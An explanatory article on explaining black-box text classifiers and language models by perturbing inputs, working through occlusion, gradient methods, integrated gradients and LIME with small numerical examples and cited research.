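# LIME, SHAP and occlusion: explaining the decisions of black-box text models by changing their inputs

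## Explaining a text model from its inputs and outputs

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single decision of a machine learning model. Each changes the input, records how the output changes, and scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. When the input is a text, the parts are usually words. LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and SHAP for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Occlusion takes its name from covering up part of an image. Researchers call these methods perturbation-based attribution, where a perturbation is a deliberate change to the input.

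A text classifier is the easiest kind of model to explain in this way. It takes a text and returns a probability for each of several categories, such as spam and legitimate, or positive and negative. Suppose a classifier is given a film review and returns 0.9 for "negative". It may have responded to the word "dull", or to the name of a director whose films happened to get bad reviews in the training data. In the second case, nobody should rely on it for next year's films. The probability alone does not show which words led to the decision.

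*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. It describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that exploits the ID number will do well on the validation data but fail on new patients. This fault would be hard to detect from the predictions and raw data, but a short list of the most influential inputs would reveal it because the list would include the ID number.

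### Tokens, scores and kept sets

A text model reads tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but an explanation can use different units. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features the model uses from the features a user sees. For example, the classifier may turn each word into a long vector of numbers, while the explanation represents the text as a list with one entry per word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

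The target score is the single output number that the explanation is about, such as the probability of "negative". A classifier with ten categories has ten possible target scores, and LIME explains each category separately. Some methods replace the probability p with its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can change how important a word seems. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 is the same size in probability as a fall from 0.50 to 0.49, but more than seventeen times as large in log-odds.

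An attribution score measures how much one part of the input counted towards the target score, and is negative if the part counted against that score. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

LIME, SHAP and occlusion all compute attribution scores by running the model on altered versions of the text. The kept set is the words that stay in place in one altered version. The removal rule determines whether the other words are deleted, replaced with a special mask token, or replaced with different words.

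Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* has a small worked case. The black box is a deep decision tree that predicts, from word counts, whether a YouTube comment is spam. Its training data come from a set of 1,956 comments on five music videos. For the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" the tree returns a spam probability of 0.99. Molnar then deletes words at random and queries the tree again:

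| Words that remain | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 |

These five queries fit two explanations. The more obvious one, which LIME also gives, is that "channel!" makes the difference. The other is that the tree gives a high score only when "For" and "my" are both present, as they are in exactly the rows that score 0.99. One more query, with only "channel!" deleted, would distinguish between the two. The conclusions this kind of explanation can support depend on which combinations of words have been tested.

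These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one decision about one text. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The permutation test, for example, shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model then predicts. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local and global importance can differ. A word that matters greatly across the dataset may have no effect on the decision about a particular text, while a word that is rare in the dataset may determine it.

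### Who has to work without the weights

A black-box model is one that a person can query for outputs but whose weights and internal states they cannot inspect. The term describes a person's access to the model, so the same network is a black box to a customer but not to the company that trained it.

Customers who pay to use a model through a programming interface can see only its inputs and outputs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example from legal advice, showing two prompts with each word shaded by its influence on the answer. The answer to the first prompt depends mostly on the alleged crime, but the answer to the second is sensitive to the person's name, which ought to be irrelevant. A law firm that saw this would have reason to investigate before using the model on clients.

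Auditors are the other large group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send queries of their own choosing and see the responses. They argue that queries expose no trade secrets, that the same test works on models built in different ways, and that an auditor can run it before a system goes into use. They add that a model's response to a query is definitely attributable to that model, whereas evidence from other kinds of access, such as the training data or the training procedure, is less conclusive.

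Cen and Alur think queries are not enough for some purposes, since black-box audits cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) goes further and argues that access to the weights helps produce reliable explanations. It also reports that, as of January 2024, some developers had voluntarily brought in outside auditors for their most advanced systems but, as far as was publicly known, had given them only black-box access and limited documentation. The case for explaining a model from queries is therefore strongest when the alternative is no explanation.

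In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) consider proprietary language models that return text but no probabilities. Users of these models must first construct a target score, whereas users of a classifier that reports its probability can skip this step.

People who have the weights may still prefer a method that ignores them. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any classifier, including future ones, so that a practitioner choosing between a random forest and a neural network could compare them on the same terms.

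### Three choices that define a method

The research literature contains a large number of methods that remove parts of an input and watch the output, and their authors describe them in very different languages. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 of them, occlusion, LIME and SHAP included, follow from three choices:

1. how the method removes features from the input (a feature being any part of the input, here a word);
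2. which behaviour of the model it explains;
3. how it summarises the results for each feature.

Let D be the set of words in the text, numbered from 1 to d, and let the kept set S be any subset of D. The first choice defines a function F that gives the model's output when only the words in S are present. Covert and colleagues require that this output not depend on the missing words, since otherwise the method has not removed them. For most methods, F also agrees with the original model when every word is present.

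The second choice turns that output into one number, u(S), the target score for the kept set S. For a local explanation, u(S) is usually the model's prediction for one class. For a global explanation, it can be the model's average accuracy over a dataset, or more exactly the average loss with its sign reversed. After these two choices, the method can learn about the model only from the values u(S). A text of d words has 2<sup>d</sup> possible kept sets, so a twenty-word sentence has 1,048,576.

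The third choice is how to condense the results, since a million numbers are too many to read. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP give each word one attribution score. Other methods in the framework return a short list of words that are enough to preserve the prediction, without scoring them.

For text, LIME deletes words, as in Molnar's example, though Covert and colleagues list only its image and tabular versions. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to language by erasing one word and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they define the score of a kept set of features as an average over the values that the missing features might have had. The text tool in the SHAP software library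 doesn't average. It produces a single altered text, replacing the missing words with the model's mask token, or with "…" if the model has none.

| Method | Removal rule for text | Target score | Summary for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Erase one word | Probability of a class, or its logarithm | Change in the target score when that word alone is missing |
| LIME | Delete words at random | Probability of a class | Weight of the word in a simple linear model fitted to the results |
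| SHAP | Put a mask token or "…" in place of missing words | Probability of a class, or another single output | Shapley value: a weighted average of the changes the word makes when it joins different kept sets |

The choice in each column of the table is independent of the others. One can delete words and then compute Shapley values, or mask words and then fit a linear model, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by combining the choices in new ways. When LIME and SHAP give different answers for the same text, the cause may be their different summaries, which most descriptions of the two methods emphasize, or it may be that one tool deleted the words and the other masked them. Researchers dispute which removal rule is right.

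The number of queries depends mainly on how a method summarises the results. Occlusion needs one query per word plus one for the original text, so a twenty-word sentence takes 21 queries. Computing the exact Shapley value requires all 2<sup>d</sup> kept sets, as does a full linear fit. In practice, LIME and SHAP both use a sample of these sets.

Covert and colleagues trace the principle of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, one of five methods for finding causes that he set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). The method compares a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause of the effect, or an indispensable part of the cause. Asking whether a story would end differently without one event is the same kind of reasoning, which psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual. Applied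 to a text model, the method identifies causes of the model's behaviour, so finding that "dull" raises the probability of "negative" does not explain why the reviewer disliked the film.

Mill's condition that the cases differ in only one respect is hard to meet with language. Deleting "not" from a sentence also shortens the sentence and may make it ungrammatical, and the model could be responding to either change. A second difficulty would remain even if deletion had no side effects. When an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own, removing any one of them changes nothing.

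### An example with three redundant words

A very small case shows this second difficulty. A review reads "dull, boring, tedious". The model returns a probability of 0.9 for "negative" if at least one of the three words remains, and 0.5 if none does. The target score is the probability of "negative", and the commas play no part. With three words there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 kept sets:

| Kept set | Probability of "negative" |
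|---|---|
| dull, boring, tedious | 0.9 |
| dull, boring | 0.9 |
| dull, tedious | 0.9 |
| boring, tedious | 0.9 |
| dull | 0.9 |
| boring | 0.9 |
| tedious | 0.9 |
| (no words) | 0.5 |

In this example, u(S) is 0.5 for the empty set and 0.9 for every other S. We stipulate these values, so no removal rule is needed. The first two of the three choices are fixed, so any difference between the methods must come from how they summarise the values.

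The model treats the words as a logical "or". The first negative word raises the probability by 0.4, and further ones add nothing. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of two or more words together is not the sum of their separate effects. If the separate effects did add up, three words that each add 0.4 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 1.7, which is impossible. The table contains everything we could learn by querying the model about these three words, yet occlusion, LIME and SHAP derive different attribution scores from it.

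## Occlusion and gradients: the effect of changing one word

On the simplest view of importance, a word matters if changing that word alone changes the output. Occlusion tests this directly, by removing one word at a time. If f(x) is the target score for the text x, the attribution score of word i is

f(x) − f(x without word i)

The occlusion score of word i is u(D) − u(S), where the kept set S contains every word except i. Scoring all d words in a text takes d + 1 queries, one for the full text and one for each word removed, and uses no other kept sets.

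Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian dog and a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They also recorded activity inside the network. For a picture of a car, the most active feature responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

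Li and colleagues tried word erasure on three recurrent neural networks that classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the model's loss (the negative log-likelihood of the correct label) when the word was erased, so the score depends heavily on how confident the model was before the erasure. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the loss by about ten, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 increases it by only about a third.

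This score is for the correct label, so a negative value means the word contributed to a mistake. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, reduced one network's loss by 82%. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" reduced it by 83%. Li and colleagues found several patterns among such words, including sentiment words that describe the plot rather than the film's quality, and sentiment words inside ironic or hypothetical remarks.

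The main argument for occlusion is that each score is the result of a direct test on the model. A score of 0.3 for "dull" means that removing the word lowered the probability by 0.3, and anyone who can query the model can repeat the comparison. The method doesn't require randomly sampling sets of words to keep or fitting a surrogate model.

However, the scores do not divide the output among the words. Suppose the tree classifies the YouTube comment as spam only when both "For" and "my" are present. Deleting either word then lowers the spam probability from 0.99 to 0.17, so each word scores 0.82. The scores add up to 1.64, twice the drop from removing both words. In other cases, the total can be well below the effect of removing the words together.

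### When words are redundant

In the review "dull, boring, tedious", removing any one word leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.9, because the other two words are enough to keep it there. Every word therefore scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the total of the scores is too low.

The zeros correctly show that deleting any one of these words leaves the probability unchanged. But removing all three lowers it by 0.4, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the review has no effect on the model's output. A zero can mean either that a word is irrelevant or that other words make it redundant.

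Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this problem saturation. In their example, a small network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output.

Prompts to language models are often redundant, and several documents in a prompt may state the same fact. The model may also have learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage correctly stating that a certain command works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. If the model learned this in training, it gives the same answer without the passage, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer.

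To measure the effect, Trinh and colleagues compared a model with a copy that they had trained further on some of the relevant documents. They checked whether four attribution methods, one of them a fast approximation of occlusion, ranked the passages in a prompt the same way for both models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was between 0.36 and 0.43, with the approximation of occlusion at 0.36. Extra training can change more about a model than the facts it has stored, so redundancy may not explain all of the disagreement. They also tried to use the scores to separate passages whose content was already in the weights from passages that were new to the model, but none of the four methods could do it.

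They regard the low scores as errors, because a supporting passage should keep its score whether or not the model already has the information. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view. They define a passage's importance as the information it adds about the model's next token beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. By this definition, two exact copies of a passage both score zero. They argue that crediting repeated statements suggests that several independent sources agreed, and would let an attacker make a planted instruction look more legitimate by repeating it.

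An example from Sengupta and colleagues shows a difficulty with their definition. Three people give directions to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats A's advice, and C says something else. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation of the left turn to credit A and give B almost no credit. But their definition treats A and B alike, so if their advice carries the same information, both score zero and the turn is left unexplained.

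Whether zero is the right score depends on how the reader uses it. It can help someone shortening a prompt find a passage to delete without changing the answer, as long as they keep its duplicate. But someone checking the answer against its evidence needs to see the supporting passage, and a zero would lead them to skip it.

### Removing several words at once

A natural remedy is to remove spans of text instead of single words. In the example, removing any two of the three words, such as "dull" and "boring", still changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the probability by 0.4, which shows their joint influence.

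The number of removals depends on which groups of words one tests. A twenty-word text contains 210 unbroken spans, including the 20 single words. But redundant words may be far apart, and removing a span that runs from "dull" in the first line to "tedious" in the last also deletes everything in between. Testing every pair of words, adjacent or not, takes 190 removals, and testing every set of three takes another 1,140. The total grows towards 2<sup>20</sup> as one includes larger sets, and one cannot tell from the text how large a set needs testing.

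Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. Finding that set exactly means trying combinations of words, so they instead trained a second network to choose which words to erase, and gave it a larger reward when it changed the decision with fewer erasures. They tested this on hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location, and the network often erased phrases about the aspect being rated. It takes the original model's internal representations as input, so this version of the search cannot be used on a black-box model.

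Another way to reduce computation is to remove large units of text first. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) does this for language models that answer questions about long documents. It measures how each removal changes the log-probability of the model's original answer. It removes one paragraph at a time, keeps the paragraphs whose removal lowers this score most, and then removes one sentence at a time from those. Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. Sentence-by-sentence occlusion takes 51 runs of the model on nearly the full prompt. Keeping only two paragraphs reduces this to 11 runs on the long prompt and 11 on one that is a fifth as long. Liu and colleagues also stored intermediate results and used smaller substitute models, both of which require access to weights. The combination made the calculation more than 300 times faster in some settings.

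The shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with several paragraphs of text. This is good evidence that redundancy within paragraphs was not a large problem in that dataset. The two would differ for a text like the three-word review, where the separate scores add up to 0 and the joint score is 0.4. Redundancy across paragraphs can also cause errors. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both can score near zero, and the method may discard both before examining their sentences.

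Span removal also doesn't determine how to divide a joint score among the words in the span. The score of 0.4 is for all three words together. An equal split may seem obvious when the words play identical roles, but there is no obvious way to divide the score for a group that contains "not", "very" and "dull".

### Gradients: a very small change to every word

Gradient methods consider an infinitesimal change to a word instead of removing it. They compute the gradient of the target score, which is the rate at which the score changes as each number in the input changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes these rates for all the inputs in one backward pass through the network. It needs the model's weights, so these methods do not work on a black-box model.

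Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to rank the pixels of an image. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of each weight indicates how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient changes the score a lot. The size of a pixel's gradient is called its saliency.

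A neural text model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that, unlike the word itself, can change by infinitesimal amounts. The gradient for a token is a list of the same size, giving the rate at which the output changes with each number in the embedding. Adding up the absolute values of these rates, or taking the length of the list as a vector, gives a single score. Both methods discard the sign, so the score shows how sensitive the output is to the word but not whether the word counted for or against it.

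The words a model is sensitive to are not always the words it relied on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed saliency for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For a simple recurrent network, the scores emphasised only the second clause and gave no credit to "I hate the movie". Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. When given the second clause alone, it confidently classified it as positive, so the first clause must have been responsible for the negative decision. Removing the first clause was in effect an occlusion test, and it exposed the error in the saliency scores.

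Gradient times input restores the sign. It multiplies each number in a word's embedding by the output's rate of change with respect to that number, then adds up the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input becomes zero. Gradient times input therefore uses the slope at the full text to estimate the occlusion score for replacing the word's embedding with zeros, and the estimate is exact for a linear model.

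In a network with sharp bends, gradient times input can badly misestimate the effect of setting an input to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit whose output is 0 until its input exceeds 10 and then equals the input minus 10. At an input of 10.1 the output is 0.1, so setting the input to zero would lower the output by 0.1. The slope there is 1, so gradient times input gives 10.1.

The choice of target score also matters. A classifier usually computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A word can therefore raise the probability of "negative" just by lowering the logits of other classes. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for explaining language models that uses logits by default for this reason. The library also multiplies gradients by the input unless the user turns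 this off.

To apply gradients to the three-word review, one has to say what the model returns when a word is partly present. Let z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> and z<sub>3</sub> run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), which corresponds to scaling each word's embedding up from zero. A smooth function that matches all eight values in the earlier table is

f(z) = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − (1 − z<sub>1</sub>)(1 − z<sub>2</sub>)(1 − z<sub>3</sub>))

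The rate of change for "dull" is 0.4(1 − z<sub>2</sub>)(1 − z<sub>3</sub>). At the full text z<sub>2</sub> and z<sub>3</sub> are both 1, so the rate is 0, and the same holds for "boring" and "tedious". Multiplying by the input still gives 0. Saliency and gradient times input therefore score every word 0, as occlusion does, because all three methods use only the model's behavior at or near the full text, where the output is flat.

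### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that if an input differs from a reference input in only one feature, and the model's outputs differ, an attribution method should give that feature a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this condition. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its output changes by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is 0.

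Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole route from the reference input, which they call the baseline, to the actual one. For the input x and baseline x′, the score of input number i is

(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance travelled. In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. For text, a word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

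In the review, the line from the empty text to the full text raises all three words together, so z<sub>1</sub> = z<sub>2</sub> = z<sub>3</sub> = t:

| t | Probability of "negative" | Rate of change for each word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.894 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The rate of change is 0.4(1 − t)². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.4/3, or about 0.133, which is each word's score and in this example also equals its Shapley value. The three scores add up to 0.4, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. For any function that is smooth enough, integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

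In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced steps, and we can use completeness to check whether there are enough steps. With four steps, using the last four rows of the table, each word scores 0.0875 and the total is 0.26 instead of the 0.4 that completeness requires. With twenty steps the total is 0.37. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

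The scores depend on the route, and the straight line is only one option. A route that brought in "dull" completely before the other words would give "dull" a score of 0.4 and "boring" and "tedious" scores of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and identical roles.

The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images. A black image is a possible input to an image classifier, and people readily see it as the absence of an object. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a zero embedding for every word, which they acknowledged is not a valid input to the model. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They used this baseline to examine a model that predicts what type of answer a question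 calls for. The scores mostly matched familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a number, but they also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### What access to the weights adds

Having the weights makes explanations faster to compute, especially for long texts. Saliency takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the number of words, while occlusion of a 2,000-word document takes 2,001 forward passes. Integrated gradients fall between the two for a document of that length. For a twenty-word sentence, their 20 to 300 gradient calculations take at least as much computation as the 21 queries of occlusion, but the number of steps does not grow automatically with the length of the text. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found that gradients also did best overall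 in a comparison across three tasks and three kinds of network.

Gradient methods require a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. The decision tree that classified YouTube comments has no useful gradient because its output is constant except where it jumps, but occlusion works on it without modification. A customer who can send only text to a neural model cannot even estimate the gradient by trial and error, because that would require small changes to the embeddings.

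Gradient methods also assume that the model's behaviour between real texts is informative about its behaviour on real texts. The formula for f(z) above is only one of many that match the eight values in the table. Adding 0.1 × (z<sub>1</sub>(1 − z<sub>1</sub>) + z<sub>2</sub>(1 − z<sub>2</sub>) + z<sub>3</sub>(1 − z<sub>3</sub>)) leaves all eight unchanged, since z(1 − z) is zero when z is 0 or 1. But it changes the gradient at the full text from 0 to −0.1 for every word, which would suggest that all three words count slightly against "negative". The integrated gradients stay at 0.133 here because the addition treats the words alike, but adding 0.1 × z<sub>1</sub>(1 − z<sub>1</sub>)z<sub>2</sub> instead would lower the score of "dull" and raise that of "boring". So two models can return the same probability for every set of these words, and therefore have the same occlusion scores, but still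 have different gradient explanations.

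## LIME: a simple model fitted around one text

Occlusion deletes one word at a time, so it cannot detect that "dull", "boring" and "tedious" jointly raise the probability of "negative". LIME deletes many combinations of words from the text, then fits a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the black box on these altered versions. This surrogate model has one coefficient per word, and the coefficients are the attribution scores.

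Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can be completely faithful to a model only if it describes the whole model, and nobody can read such a description of a complex model. They therefore require only local fidelity, which means the explanation must match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. A simple model can do this even if it can't match the complex model everywhere, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding border. For a text, the nearby inputs are versions of it with some words missing.

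### The algorithm

Suppose the text x has d different words. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which of them each altered version keeps, so the original text is a row of ones. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Pick at random how many words to delete, from 1 to d, and then which ones. Delete every occurrence of those words.
2. Run the black box on the altered text z and record the target score f(z).
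3. Give the altered text a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times.
5. Choose the K words that best account for the recorded scores.
6. Fit a linear model that uses only those K words, counting each altered text according to its weight.

The weight in step 3 is

π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered text and the original. The number σ, called the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. When s of the d words are missing, D = 1 − √(1 − s/d), which is 0 for the full text and 1 for the empty one.

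Steps 5 and 6 are an approximate solution to a minimisation problem. Among all linear models g, LIME looks for the one with the smallest value of

Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the N altered texts and measures how badly g imitates the black box. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would mean trying a huge number of combinations, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A large Lasso penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, and as it shrinks, words enter the model one after another. LIME keeps the first K words and refits their coefficients without the Lasso penalty.

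The *lime package* differs from the paper here. According to its documentation, it explains a decision with ten words by default, and it picks them by fitting a model to all the words and keeping those with the largest weights. It uses the Lasso only on request. Its final fit also includes a small penalty on the squared coefficients. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) argue that this penalty is negligible for a document of a few dozen words, because the default 5,000 altered texts outweigh it.

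Those 5,000 queries account for most of the computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

### The three-word review

The review "dull, boring, tedious" is short enough to use all eight kept sets instead of a sample. Let every kept set have the same weight, and let the surrogate use all three words with no penalty. The coefficient of a word is then the average target score over the sets that contain it, minus the average over the sets that don't. The four sets with "dull" all score 0.9. The four without it score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.8. So "dull" gets 0.10, as do the other two words, and the fitted model is

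0.70 + 0.10 × (number of words kept)

| Words kept | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

LIME therefore gives credit to words that occlusion scores at zero, but its surrogate imitates the black box poorly. It predicts 1.0 for the full review, where the black box returns 0.9, and it implies that deleting all three words lowers the probability by 0.3, when the true fall is 0.4. A straight line cannot rise once and then stay flat, as the black box's probability does, so least squares spreads the error over all eight sets.

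The coefficients also depend on the weights. The software computes the weight as exp(−D²/2ν²), which only changes the scale on which one measures the width, and its default is ν = 0.25. (The documentation gives the default as 25 because the program multiplies distances by 100.) Refitting the surrogate to the same eight kept sets with narrower kernels gives these results:

| Width ν | Weight with one word missing | Weight with two missing | Weight of the empty text | Coefficient of each word |
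|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

This model behaves differently only on the empty text, and the narrower kernels give that version almost no weight, so the coefficients fall towards the occlusion score, which is zero. The coefficients approach the occlusion scores for any text and any model. If the weight is concentrated on the full text and its d single-word deletions, the surrogate has d + 1 scores to match. It also has d + 1 adjustable numbers, a constant and d coefficients, so it can match every score exactly. The coefficient of word i must then be f(x) − f(x without word i). With a very narrow kernel, LIME therefore gives nearly the same scores as occlusion but takes more computation.

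Narrowing the kernel can also raise the scores. If the tree classifies the YouTube comment as spam only when both "For" and "my" are present, equal weights give each of these words 0.41, and the two scores add up to the true drop of 0.82. A very narrow kernel gives each word its occlusion score of 0.82. Both answers are correct, because the narrow kernel measures the effect of deleting a word from an otherwise complete text, while the wide one measures the average effect of deleting it from texts already missing many other words.

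### What the user has to choose

Leaving the kernel width at its default is still a choice. The formula above then gives a weight of 0.50 to a text that has lost half its words and 0.14 to one that has lost three quarters. An explanation with this setting is only loosely local, since half-deleted texts have a large influence on it. Mardaoui and Garreau also note that the weight depends only on how many words are missing. Deleting "not" from a review therefore lowers its weight as much as deleting "the", even if losing "not" reverses the meaning.

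Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they show that the choice can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one document, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A user who saw only one of these results would not know that the sign depended on the width.

The second choice is the number of altered texts. For a twenty-word text, 5,000 samples cover less than half a percent of the possible sets of kept words, and they delete each word on its own about twelve times. In a text with 200 different words, there is only about one such deletion for every eight words. For most words, then, LIME never compares the full text with the text missing only that word, as occlusion does. It has to infer their effects from texts in which many other words are missing too.

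The third is K, the number of words in the explanation. A short list is easier to read, but a word can be missing from it just because the list was full. If K is 2 for the three-word review, LIME must leave out one of three words that play identical roles, and it picks which one at random. A reader could easily conclude that the model ignored the missing word.

By default, the software treats every occurrence of a word as one unit, so "good" gets a single score even if it appears once in praise and once in "not good". It can instead score each position separately, putting a placeholder where a word is missing, but this means estimating more coefficients from the same number of samples. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the deleted words with fluent text.

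### What the coefficients mean for simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau studied models whose workings are already known, to check whether LIME describes them correctly. They proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of altered texts grows, and they derived a formula for those values. It follows that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

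If a model returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Suppose instead that the model is a small tree that returns 1 if the text contains "food" or both "about" and "everything", and that a long review contains all three words. For a wide kernel, the formula gives roughly 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two, and close to zero for the rest of the text. This matches how the tree works, since "food" is sufficient alone and the others are useful only as a pair. Occlusion would score all three at zero, because deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1.

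If "dull", "boring" and "tedious" appear in a long review and affect the model as before, the same formula gives each about 0.12. A random deletion from a long text can remove all three words and still leave half of the others, so the default kernel does not discard the evidence as it does for the three-word review.

They also analysed linear models that use TF-IDF, a measure of a word's importance that is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in other documents. In such a model, a word contributes its TF-IDF value times the model's coefficient for it. LIME returns about 1.36 times this contribution, so it ranks the words correctly but gives them scores that are too large. This happens because the version of TF-IDF they studied rescales each document's vector of values to a fixed length, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words increase.

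In 100 runs with the default settings, the coefficients were close to these predictions for two documents, one with 29 different words and one with 35. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words when the model is simple and the text is short. Ribeiro and colleagues provide further evidence from decision trees and logistic regressions that they trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

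The theory does not cover neural networks or the selection of K words. It also does not show that 5,000 samples are enough, because the number of samples that guarantees accuracy in Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem includes the factor e<sup>10/ν²</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>69</sup> at the default width. LIME needs far fewer in practice, but the evidence for this comes from experiments.

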